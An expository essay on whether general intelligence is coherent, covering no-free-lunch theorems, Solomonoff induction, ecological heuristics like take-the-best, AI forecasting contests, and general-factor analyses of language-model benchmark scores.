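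Experience can teach a learner which bias to adopt only if the learner already has a bias about how problems follow one another. Suppose a learner has faced a hundred problems, each of them one of the eight functions on three inputs, and every one was a constant function. If the eight functions are numbered from 0 to 7, the learner's history is itself a function, whose inputs are the first problem, the second problem and so on, and whose labels are the numbers 0 to 7. The counting proof therefore also applies to this function. Among all the histories that begin with these hundred problems, each of the eight functions comes next equally often, so the hundred problems alone give the learner no reason to expect another constant function.

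The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day the environment presents one number, and only creatures that answer with the same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportions, only one survivor in nineteen will answer correctly when a new number comes up on the fourth day. Natural selection improves their chances on new numbers only if some functions were more common than others from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started this way, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

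### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed an extremely broad inductive bias in 1964. Solomonoff induction treats every possible program as a predictor of the next bit in a sequence, and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a starting weight of 2^(−*ℓ*). It combines all the programs' predictions, giving more influence to programs that have predicted well. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence uses the same 2^(−*ℓ*) weighting for environments.

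Suppose a predictor that gave probability *p* to the bit that actually came next loses −log₂ *p* points. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, and one point if it gave the bit a 50 percent chance. Let *ν*(*x*) be the probability that one expert gives to a whole sequence *x*, *w* that expert's starting weight, and *ξ*(*x*) the probability that the combination gives. The combination includes the expert's contribution, so *ξ*(*x*) is at least *w* × *ν*(*x*). Taking logarithms gives

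loss of the combination − loss of the expert ≤ log₂(1/*w*) = *ℓ*

If some 500-bit program predicts a sequence of a million bits perfectly, Solomonoff induction loses at most 500 points over the entire sequence. Someone who gave every bit a 50 percent chance of being 1 would lose a million points.

Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as proof that general learning is possible, since the method assumes only that the world has some kind of structure. Wolpert replies that such results do not refute his theorems, because they assume that short programs deserve more weight. Both are right, because the theorems show that a learner needs some bias and Solomonoff induction shows that this bias can be very broad.

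Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score exactly. A preference for simplicity can also mislead. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that must learn to label the sixteen four-bit strings, where the correct label is always the string's first bit. If its examples are the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the examples were chosen by tossing a coin, the learner would very probably find the right rule.

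A deeper objection is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe things. Leike and Hutter's rigged machines illustrate the same problem for universal intelligence. A programmer could invent a language with a one-letter command for the sequence 0, 0, 1 and no short way to write 0, 0, 0. In general, any set of weights is a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always assign the shortest codes to whatever has the most weight. Lattimore and Hutter expect the differences between natural choices of description language to fade once a problem has more than about 1,000 inputs, but that leaves open which choices count as natural.

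Ebtekar and colleagues answer by replacing simplicity with accessibility. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command, so for that person it is highly accessible. They give Solomonoff induction access to everything the learner already has, including its software, its data and any programming languages it knows, and favour programs that are short given all of this. They then compare it with any rival predictor and prove that

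extra loss compared with the rival ≤ *I* + a constant

Here *I* is the number of bits by which the rival's code would shorten the description of the data, for someone who already has everything the learner has. The constant depends on the basic computer that runs the programs, but not on the rival or the data. A rival cannot win by much unless its code contains extra information about the data, such as next year's football results if the task is to predict them.

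This result reduces the arbitrariness, though critics could say that it only moves the arbitrary choice from the language to the stock of information. A learner can't choose what it already knows in the way a theorist can choose a language.

The justification is still modest. It shows that if the world stops following patterns, no other method the learner could realistically have used would have done much better, but it does not show that the patterns will continue. It also assumes unlimited computing power, so it does not show that a broad learner will beat a specialist on a real computer. Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that leading AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

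### Generality over which problems?

The theorems prove that no learner is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. A person, a chess program and a coin flip all get the same average score. LeCun is right that humans are not general in this sense, but no other learner is either. The theorems therefore can't show that humans are narrow compared with some other possible mind, because both would have the same average.

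Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws the stronger conclusion that the claim that a system "is AGI" is undefined unless it specifies a distribution, meaning how often each task occurs. Majumdar treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The proof uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent can meet the standard if only the first task ever occurs, but fails if only the second does.

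This is correct, but it proves very little about AGI. By the same reasoning, nobody is good at mathematics, because anyone could be given an exam made up entirely of questions they can't answer. We can still usefully judge mathematical ability because reasonable exams mostly identify the same people as good. Majumdar's extreme distributions don't show that reasonable lists of tasks would identify different systems as general.

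Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI, but the proof works only for larger changes. It moves weight onto a task that the system fails, and the amount moved must exceed the failure rate the definition allows. If a general system may fail 5 percent of the time, the proof has to give more than 5 percent of the weight to that one task. A change of that size could still matter in practice.

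Majumdar's argument and the theorems are both compatible with generality over the problems that occur in our world, so a forecaster can accept all of these proofs and still expect one system to master most of the tasks people care about. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how much those tasks have in common and whether a system with realistic resources can exploit the similarities. Counting functions cannot answer either question.

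## When simple rules fitted to an environment beat general methods

The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle how broad and narrow methods compare on the problems people actually face, with limited data. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this by comparing simple decision rules with general statistical methods, and the simple rules have often done better.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, compared human rationality to a pair of scissors. One blade is the mind's limited computing ability and the other is the structure of the task, so someone who studies only one blade can't explain how the scissors cut. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues built a research programme on this idea, which they call the study of ecological rationality. They investigate which heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information by design, succeed in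 which environments, and why.

Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) gives the example of a baseball player running to catch a ball. If the ball is already high in the air, the player can fix their gaze on it and adjust their running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This brings them to where the ball lands, and they can ignore the wind, the spin and the ball's initial speed. The rule fails just after the batter hits the ball, when the player has to keep the ball's image rising at a constant rate instead.

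Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that such shortcuts can be more accurate than a thorough analysis, even when gathering and processing information takes no effort. Before that, researchers had usually defended these shortcuts as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy.

### Take-the-best

The heuristic called take-the-best is for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate it with the question of which of two American cities has more homeless people per head. The person knows several yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each city. A cue's validity is

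*R* / (*R* + *W*)

where *R* is the number of pairs of cities in which the cue points to the right one and *W* the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which both cities have the same value don't count. Someone using take-the-best follows three steps:

1. Check the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which one city has a 1 and the other a 0.
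3. Choose the city with the 1.

If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses. The table shows four cities from a dataset published in 1987, with the most valid cue at the top.

| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vacancy rate below median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature above median | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment above median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
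| Poverty above median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public housing below median | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Rent control, the first cue, has a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles has it and Chicago doesn't, so the person correctly picks Los Angeles without looking at the other five cues. Los Angeles and New York match on the first five cues, so the person uses the sixth, public housing, and is right again. The rule wrongly picks New York over Chicago, because New York has rent control but Chicago had more homeless people per head. Over all six pairs, take-the-best gets five right and uses two cues on average.

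Tallying is a different heuristic, in which the person counts each city's 1s. The totals are 6 for Los Angeles, 5 for New York, 4 for Chicago and 3 for New Orleans, so tallying gives the same five right answers and the same mistake, but it uses all six cues. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, also uses every cue. It calculates the weight for each cue that makes the overall fit to known cases as close as possible.

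### Twenty prediction problems

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods on 20 real data sets, which ranged from 11 to 395 objects and from 3 to 19 cues. The questions included which of two houses sold for more, which professor earned more, which Chicago high school had the higher dropout rate and which place had more ozone in its air. The researchers randomly split the objects in half, fitted each method's cue order or weights to one half, and tested the method on pairs from the other.

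| Method | Average cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Before showing these results in talks, Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked the audience to guess them. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to predict 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

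A lead of three points is small, though, and the tests may have put regression at a disadvantage. In the homelessness data, the researchers reduced temperatures, poverty rates and other measurements to whether a city was above or below the median, which discards detail that regression could have used. Martignon and Kathryn Laskey also tried a more sophisticated general method on the same 20 problems, a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another. After days of computing, its average accuracy was up to three percentage points higher than that of take-the-best.

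Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against a neural network and other flexible learners on a different task, judging which of two German cities has more people. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods with training samples of up to 40 percent of the cities, and did worse than they did with larger samples. But Chater and colleagues scored each method partly on cities from its training sample, which rewards memorization. When Brighton scored several flexible learners only on new cities, take-the-best beat them at every sample size. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that its advantage over such methods is most dependable when the training sample is small.

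### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula from statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A learning method can give different answers when it is fitted to different samples of the same size from the same environment. Bias is the gap between its average answer over many such samples and the truth. Variance measures how much its answers change from sample to sample. Noise is the random part of the outcome, which no method can predict.

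Suppose the right answer is 10. A rigid method gives 9 whatever sample it gets, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. A flexible method gives 7 on half the samples and 13 on the rest. Its answers average 10, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9. Ignoring noise, the mean squared error is 1 for the rigid method and 9 for the flexible one. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the flexible method matches the rigid one when it has nine times as much data, and is more accurate with any more than that.

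Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with daily temperatures in London. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. The most flexible curves matched the 30 days most closely, but a fairly simple curve, a degree-4 polynomial, predicted other days best. They then invented a location where the true curve had degree 3. The degree-2 curve made better predictions there than the degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true curve exactly.

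Take-the-best keeps variance low by leaving out how the cues depend on one another. A more careful variant re-ranks the remaining cues after each step to account for what the earlier cues have already revealed. This variant fits known cases better, but on the German cities it predicted new cases less accurately than take-the-best, and about as accurately as the neural network and similar methods. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues describe an even more thorough search, in which researchers found which of all 362,880 possible orders of nine cues worked best on half the cities. On the other half, that order was less accurate than a simple ranking by validity.

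### Environments that favour simple rules

By this account, take-the-best should do well when observations are few and noisy, because variance then causes most of the error. Overlapping cues also help. If poor cities nearly always have high unemployment, checking unemployment adds little once you know a city is poor.

A third structure that favours take-the-best is a steep fall in the importance of the cues. Suppose the best weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A city that leads on the first cue can't lose, because the other three add up to only 7. Stopping at the first difference gives the same answer as adding up all the weighted cues, and Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that no weighted sum can beat take-the-best here. They found this structure in 4 of the 20 datasets. But take-the-best still has to learn the order of the cues from a sample. In one such simulated environment with unrelated cues,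 Gigerenzer and Brighton found that the more careful variant predicted better than take-the-best because it had lower variance.

Other environments favour other rules. Tallying does better when there are very many cues, because weak cues can correct one another's mistakes. An even simpler rule, dividing money equally among the options, does well in investing, where the environment is noisy and there is little relevant data. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out the best way to divide money among investments, but he split his own retirement money equally. A later study compared equal division with 14 optimizing methods on seven investment problems, giving the methods ten years of data for each monthly decision. Equal division ranked first, second and fifth on three measures of success, and none of the 14 methods consistently earned better returns.

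Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and three co-authors, including Gigerenzer, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses one number. Google's system used enormous numbers of internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, because the official figures arrived a week or two late. The simple rule assumed that this week's share equals the latest official figure. Over the roughly eight years the researchers examined, the rule's average error was about half that of Google's system.

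Besides being simple, the rule had the advantage of using the last official figure, which is very informative because flu rates usually change slowly from week to week. Google's system left that figure out of its weekly estimates for most of the time it ran. David Lazer and colleagues had shown in 2014 that combining the official figures with Google's estimates worked better than using either alone. The flu study is good evidence that a large amount of search data was a poor substitute for the last official figure, but it does not show that forecasters should have ignored the searches.

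### Ignoring information or discounting it

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love generalized this objection in 2018. They treated heuristics as extreme cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a prior, an initial belief about what is likely, and revises it as data come in. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the learner's prior is that a cue has a weight of 1, like every other cue, while data from *n* cases suggest a weight of 3. If *k* is the strength of the prior, the learner settles on

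(3*n* + 1*k*) / (*n* + *k*)

With 20 cases, the weight is 3 when *k* is 0, as in ordinary regression, and 2 when *k* is 20. As *k* grows without limit, the weight approaches 1 whatever the data, and a learner who gives every cue a weight of 1 is tallying. Parpart and her colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best both correspond to priors of infinite strength. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength predicted better than the heuristics and ordinary regression.

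If Parpart and her colleagues are right, the heuristics beat regression because regression gives too much weight to a small sample, and giving the extra information less weight would work even better than discarding it. This would explain the less-is-more results without implying that ignorance is itself an advantage. However, they deliberately set aside limits on computation. Someone who must decide quickly from a handful of cases may be unable to work out how strong a prior should be, and a crude rule could then be the best method available.

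The formula also shows why more data favour flexible learners. With a moderate *k*, the data outweigh the prior as *n* grows, but no amount of data outweighs an infinitely strong prior. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that the better method can depend on sample size. The comparisons with take-the-best involved dozens or hundreds of objects. A language model such as Astra has trained on an enormous amount of text, so these small-sample results are weak evidence about its limits.

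Gigerenzer and Brighton argue from bias and variance that a mind can control variance only by giving up general-purpose learning, at least to some degree, and is therefore better off with a toolbox of specialized heuristics. The first part is right if "general-purpose" means having no inductive bias, since the no-free-lunch theorems already rule out success without one. But a bias doesn't have to be specific to one subject. The neural networks that Goldblum and colleagues studied tended toward simple solutions, and this bias helped them with both images and airline delays.

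Take-the-best is a bias that works across subjects. Czerlinski and her colleagues used the same three steps for homelessness, house prices and ozone, changing only the cues and their order. The rule suits problems where data are scarce and cues overlap, a statistical pattern found in many fields. It is therefore very different from the mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby proposed, each of which serves one kind of problem, such as helping relatives. A critic of general intelligence who cites take-the-best has to explain why such a broadly useful rule counts as specialized.

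### Choosing the rule

Having many simple rules helps only if a person can pick the right one for the situation. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that psychologists are far from fully understanding how people do this. Part of their answer is that what people remember limits which rules they can use. A visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who had heard of Andy Roddick but not of his opponent, Tommy Robredo, could not compare the two players' records, but could bet on the name they recognized, and Roddick won. Across the Wimbledon matches of 2003 and 2005, picking the recognized player predicted winners at least as well as the official rankings and the experts' seedings.

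People can also learn which rule to use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked participants to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues such as profitability. Participants judged the first 24 pairs without feedback and the rest with it. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90 percent of the time for one group, and a weighted sum of all the cues did so equally often for the other. Choices that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

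The participants thus found a suitable rule without anyone telling them which environment they were in. An ability to do this for any task would be a strong candidate for general intelligence, even if every available rule were narrow. Developers do much the same when they choose between learning methods by cross-validation. Rieskamp and Otto's experiment is only slight evidence that people can find suitable rules for any task, because it tested one kind of judgement and gave participants the relevant cues.

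Learning which rule to trust also takes data, so variance is a problem here too. Suppose one rule is right 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and their successes are independent. The worse rule will have the better record about 24 percent of the time after ten trials of each, and about 6 percent of the time after a hundred. A learner with very few examples of a new kind of problem needs some other basis for choosing a rule, such as the problem's resemblance to ones it has met before.

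### Forecasting contests in an uncertain world

Gigerenzer later applied this thinking to AI in what he calls the stable-world principle. He holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. Chess has fixed rules, so a machine can master it, but wars, elections and markets keep producing situations that past data do not cover. If the principle is right, people should keep an advantage over AI in forecasting such events.

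Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though by then he was also working with a company that makes AI forecasters. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The contest covers a wide variety of events.

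*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the most direct comparison, a separate Metaculus contest. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The AI team had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every AI system. Choosing the right systems also matters, because a team of all 274 entrants trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

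In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction, on a benchmark called ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who gave every event a 50 percent chance would score 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems. Wilson's comparison is better evidence, because on ForecastBench the two groups answered different questions, the superforecasters in 2024 and the AI systems later, and the institute says its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time.

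The AI systems improved at something people had been better at. Skill matters in forecasting these events, even though both of those scores are closer to guesswork than to perfection. Ordinary people average 62.8 on ForecastBench, and the professionals' 20-point lead in 2025 shows that contests of this kind can separate good forecasters from poor ones.

A defender of the stable-world principle could reply that the world is fairly stable over a few months. One question in the spring contest was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the previous quarter's figure is a good starting point. People may still do better on harder kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to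 thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on these. But people have no clear advantage in a field that is changing very fast. Both top human and top AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in the summer of 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5 percent.

The contests are therefore strong evidence against the claim that complex AI is unsuited to uncertainty, at least over a few months. They do not contradict the experiments with take-the-best, because the AI systems had far more information than a small table of cues. A regression includes no prior knowledge of cities, so it has to estimate every weight from the sample. A language model asked about a ceasefire has already trained on accounts of many earlier ones, which can serve as the kind of moderate prior that worked best for Parpart and her colleagues.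 Broad knowledge can thus reduce variance, which Gigerenzer and Brighton expected specialized rules to do.

Specialization still helps AI forecasters. According to Alexander, those that match or beat the best human forecasters are usually specialized systems that start-ups have equipped with forecasting software. But he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind, and expects them to match the best humans by the end of 2026.

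## Whether AI test scores rise and fall together

General models forecast nearly as well as specialized AI systems, which suggests that forecasting skill improves along with models' other skills. If most skills improve together, a single number could track them all, and a forecast of AGI would have a much clearer target. Psychologists have looked for such a number in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now apply the same methods to benchmarks.

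### How to find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained this. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.

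To look for a general factor, a researcher rescales each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, until there are as many components as tests. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so dividing the first eigenvalue by that number gives the share of the variation that the first component explains.

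Suppose that *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, which is zero or more. The first eigenvalue is then

1 + (*K* − 1)*r*

If every pair of five tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains 20 percent of the variation when *r* is 0, 60 percent when it is 0.5 and 90 percent when it is 0.875. In people, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

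Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95 percent of random tables of the same size. Many researchers also prefer factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to one test, such as the effect of a confusingly worded question. A factor that explains 75 percent of the shared variation therefore explains less than 75 percent of the total.

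### Why one factor need not have one cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, which is the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would explain it. The pattern is very robust. General factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and they predict school results, job performance and health. But the pattern could exist without a single capacity behind it, just as a stock market index summarizes thousands of share prices without setting them.

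Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. The first component of five such tests would explain about 60 percent of the variation, as much as it does in people, although none of the 100 abilities matters more than any other.

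In the mutualism theory of Han van der Maas and colleagues, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which in turn makes reading easier. Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway propose in their process overlap theory that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, especially those that control attention, so a weakness in these processes lowers many scores at once.

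All these theories predict positive correlations between test scores, but they differ on what happens when one ability improves. If there is a single general ability, raising it would raise every score. In Thomson's model, improving one of the 100 abilities would slightly raise the scores on the tests that draw on it and leave the others unchanged. AI developers who want to know which theory fits their models can't find out from correlations alone.

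### The general factor in AI models

In an influential early study, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed redundant ones, and analysed how the remaining 591 did on 12 tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and that one factor explained about 66 percent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac also tried to group the tests by the broad abilities that psychologists recognize in people, such as reasoning and knowledge, but the groupings did not fit the data acceptably. They said the models showed achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence of the kind of reasoning people use on unfamiliar problems.

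Researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models and on other tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation in scores. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers 83 models and six areas of creativity, one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation, and 76.8 percent after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability. The research group Epoch AI, in *Benchmark correlations*, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

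Krakauer's main analysis is small enough to check by hand. It covers 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. They should add up to exactly 5 but add up to 5.03, a difference too small to matter here. The first component's share is

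4.50 / 5.03 ≈ 0.9

or about 90 percent. Krakauer also calculates an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares:

5.03² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 25.3 / 20.4 ≈ 1.2

This number would be 5 if all five eigenvalues were equal, and 1 if a single component explained all the variance. So the five tests rank these models almost as a single test would, even though they seem to measure different skills.

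### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. The table shows each period's results on four of the five benchmarks, excluding GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
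| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all started by training ever larger networks on ever more text, and later specialized. Some built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and others concentrated on code or tool use.

The fall to 64 percent is very weak evidence for this, because it comes from only four models. If two tests are unrelated and their scores follow a normal distribution, a sample of four models is equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1. Krakauer accepts that four models cannot confirm a second factor. The earlier fall, from 92 to 77 percent across all five benchmarks, is somewhat better evidence because the second and third periods each had seven models. But models were getting closer to full marks on some of these tests, and scores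 that bunch near the top can correlate less even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of all 19 models and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders then sum to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming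 at 0.53, which suggests two smaller groups of skills beneath the general factor.

### One dimension or several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used newer and more complete data from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. It covers 96 configurations, each a single model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than random data would usually produce, kept one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with tools, but they did not form a separate factor under the rules Zhu had set in advance.

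Zhu then hid one of these four benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Each configuration's average score alone explained 77 percent of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 percent with a linear method, a small gain that was unlikely to be due to chance. The three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did. With decision-tree methods, the average predicted scores better than the three factors, but these methods were less accurate overall on the work benchmarks.

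These results are compatible, because a second dimension can improve predictions slightly even when it is too small to pass parallel analysis. The average score is enough for most purposes, but someone choosing a model for a particular job has some reason to look at the separate scores too.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, reached a similar result with 65 models and 163 tasks. They gave a model 16 well-chosen questions and used its answers, together with other models' results, to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not attempted. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. A method with one general factor and three others did better than a method with a single factor. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested the results apply to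 them too.

The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule used to count them. Zhu notes that one team found three factors among 29 language models, and another, using a more lenient rule, found eight among 60. Studies agree on a large general factor, and that finding is more secure than any count of the smaller ones.

### Size and release date

A large general factor could arise simply because some models are bigger than others. Kearns tested this with 4,395 openly available models from a leaderboard and 19 groups of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between groups was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48,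 and a few pairs became slightly negative. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but most of it remains. Some of the remainder may arise because most models on the leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of originals, as Krumdick and colleagues point out.

Kearns goes further, arguing that the dominant factor in studies like Ilić and Gignac's is largely a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis of the 19 groups, one factor explained 72 percent of the shared variation. When Kearns added size to the analysis and transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship, the largest factor explained only 41 percent. But the figure was also 41 percent with the transformation alone, so the transformation, rather than size, seems to account for the drop.

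Release date can produce a general factor even if skills are unrelated. Suppose models average 20 points on each of two tests in one year, 50 in the next and 80 in the year after. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and the two tests' scores are uncorrelated. The variance is 600 between years and 100 within years, so with equal numbers of models each year, the correlation across all three years is 600/700, or about 0.86.

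In real scores, unlike in this example, much of the correlation remains after researchers adjust for date. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend from each of the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. In a three-factor analysis by Zhu, adjusting for date lowered the largest factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the true change could be zero. For 58 configurations, Zhu also knew how much computing power was used in training, and adjusting for both that and date did not lower the share further.

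It is debatable whether size and date should count as distortions. Zhu observes that newer models really are better, so removing the trend removes real progress. Similarly, if enlarging a network improves its mathematics, programming and reading together, a generalist would call that generality. A forecaster can use the fact that one input raises many abilities without knowing whether those abilities share a mechanism.

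### Two explanations for the same scores

That use of the general factor is safe only while developers keep doing whatever makes the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers fund work on them all. AlphaGo fitted the contingent picture because it could only play Go. Early language models fitted the deep one, since training on ordinary web text made them better than specialized programs at many language tasks.

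Benchmark scores would look much the same whether general intelligence is one thing or many separate competences. Language models all train on overlapping text from the internet. A developer who collects more of it gets more mathematics, code and history, so all three scores can rise even if the model learns each subject separately. Developers can also tune their models for popular benchmarks. If the best-funded companies do this for every well-known test, the general factor, meaning the shared variation in scores across tests, partly measures their budgets and effort.

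Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world, though it does not consider it strong. In its data, the first component explained about half of the variation in test scores. The second was borderline statistically significant, and was higher for models that were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test is to train a model on one subject and measure the effect on others.

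The difference matters for forecasting how models will do on tasks that existing benchmarks don't cover. In a deep world, a model that keeps improving at today's tests should also improve at tasks nobody has thought of testing. In a contingent world, it will improve at those tasks only when somebody invests in them, so progress could remain very broad for years without extending to the tasks developers neglect.

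### Abilities missing from the analysis

A test that every model fails cannot contribute to a general factor, because scores that are all zero cannot correlate with anything. Researchers also tend to leave out abilities that they can measure in only a few models. Zhu excluded the only benchmark that involved images, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. The resulting factor is general across twelve kinds of text-based task, but it is not evidence of whether scores for vision or physical skill rise and fall with the rest.

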